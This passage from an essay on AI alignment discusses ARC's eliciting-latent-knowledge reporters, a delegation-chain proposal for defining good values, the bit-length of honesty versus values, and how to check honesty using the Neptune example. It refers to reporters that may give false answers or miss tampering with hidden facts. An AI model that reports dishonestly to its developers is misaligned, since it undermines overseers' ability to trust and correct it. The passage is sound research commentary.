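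This argument isn't an impossibility proof, and the researchers didn't claim it was. They hadn't shown that repeating the process would ever reach the end, and they assumed that developers could keep finding predictors with the right variables. Critics pointed out that the argument moves from questions with objective answers to questions without them. They also suggested that a reporter could answer "ambiguous" in strange cases, so that a planner could avoid those cases and choose plans under which the diamond is clearly safe.

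The critics seem right about the diamond. A reporter that refuses to answer about anything unusual can leave out our values, though this means refusing some good plans. The dog's owner faces a different difficulty. The question "Will the dog be able to eat ordinary food?" has a clear answer that would have exposed the plan, but an owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules probably wouldn't think to ask it. Her list of questions then contains much of what she values, so it is another place where the bits of the evaluation can end up.

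### Delegating the rest

Christiano and colleagues argue that plain answers might nevertheless be enough to define acceptable goals for a powerful AI system. They don't propose asking the system how good the distant future would be. People might need concepts they don't yet have to understand the answer, for example to decide whether some alien form of life matters morally. Their sketch instead relies on a chain of delegation:

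1. You compare the possible versions of yourself a day from now, under the different actions the system might take. Honest answers to plain questions show you which of them had enough to eat, for example.
2. You choose the one you would most like to hand decisions to. (You could also choose someone wiser.)
3. That person, as the system predicts them, chooses the next person in the same way, and so on for a long time.
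4. The system picks the action it predicts the last person in the chain would most approve of.

The system can expect almost any future person to want to be alive, free and well supplied with resources, so it doesn't need to know in detail what the last person will think. It can protect people now, acquire influence on their behalf, and leave the difficult decisions to them. In a comment in *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, an ARC researcher similarly says that AI should give people the time and safety to work out what they want, and shouldn't replace their moral deliberation.

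This could also make good values short, measured in bits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the delegation procedure takes 5,000 bits and your preferences about the next day take 50,000. With the narrow translation of 50 concepts, good values would take 116,000 bits, compared with 61,000 for honesty and 11,011,000 for writing everything out. This doesn't contradict complexity of value, which Arbital limits to goals that developers write down directly. The rest of the evaluation still exists, but future people supply it.

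One of the plan's several weak points is that small errors could add up along the chain. If each choice had a one in 1,000 chance of going badly wrong, a chain of 1,000 choices would have about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding every error. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, because how they live today shapes who they will be tomorrow. That is fair, but in ordinary life a person can notice an error and recover, and the chain allows this only if the system predicts the recovery correctly.

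Manipulation is harder to deal with. Suppose a brilliant marketer shows you a ten-second advertisement, and five years later you decide to devote your life to making paperclips. No single day looks wrong, so plain questions don't expose the manipulation. ARC tentatively suggests comparing many possible worlds that look equally good to you beforehand, such as worlds where you saw different advertisements. In almost all of them you don't care about paperclips, so the system should distrust the exception. But an unusual result isn't always bad. If most atmospheres unlike ours would slowly drive people mad, sanity would be the exception, and a system using this method would distrust it. The system would then need a further principle, such as keeping people in the conditions they are adapted to.

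Christiano and colleagues also concede that the system must understand people's local preferences, including what they mean by "safe". The procedure therefore uses a small part of the evaluation from the first step. They offer the procedure to illustrate why narrow answers may suffice, not as a finished design. If something like it worked, honest answers would be part of good values rather than a separate target to compare with them.

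### Short to state, easy to learn, easy to check

A short target isn't necessarily easy to learn. An encryption key can be only 128 bits long, but nobody can find it by trying every possibility. English vocabulary takes far more bits to describe, but language models learn it easily because ordinary text contains plenty of evidence about each word.

Length also matters less if developers have no control over what training selects. If training picked specifications by chance, an 11,000-bit target would come up about once in 2^11,000 attempts and a million-bit target even more rarely, so developers could not expect to get either. A participant in the exchange between Barnett and Yudkowsky made a similar point, and added that complexity matters in practice when developers have partial control. A preference for simplicity then determines whatever they leave unspecified.

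It is therefore more useful to compare which bits the training data provides evidence about. Ordinary questions provide evidence about most of the translation needed for honesty, but none about the choice between the two reporters. For good values, ordinary text and behaviour provide evidence about most of what people want, but not about which of their actions are mistakes. A system could learn nearly all of either target and still get the remaining bits wrong, and those bits matter most when people are mistaken.

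Honesty and good values also differ in how they can be checked. A false report is easy to catch when people can see the answer for themselves. It is harder to catch when the facts are hidden, and Friedl and colleagues point out that the system's beliefs may be hidden from developers too. Moral judgments are easy to check in familiar cases where nearly everyone agrees, but there may be no accepted way to check them in new cases.

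However, some hidden facts are eventually observed. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had identified the planet. In September 1846 Johann Galle found it with a telescope about one degree from the predicted place. The astronomers' report was honest before he looked, and his observation showed that it was also nearly true. Developers could test a reporter in the same way, by recording its answers about things nobody can yet observe, keeping them out of training, and waiting for a better instrument. This wouldn't cover facts that stay hidden, or tampering that the new instrument also fails to detect. Still, this check on honesty is mostly unavailable for good values, because no instrument will show whether a moral judgment was right.
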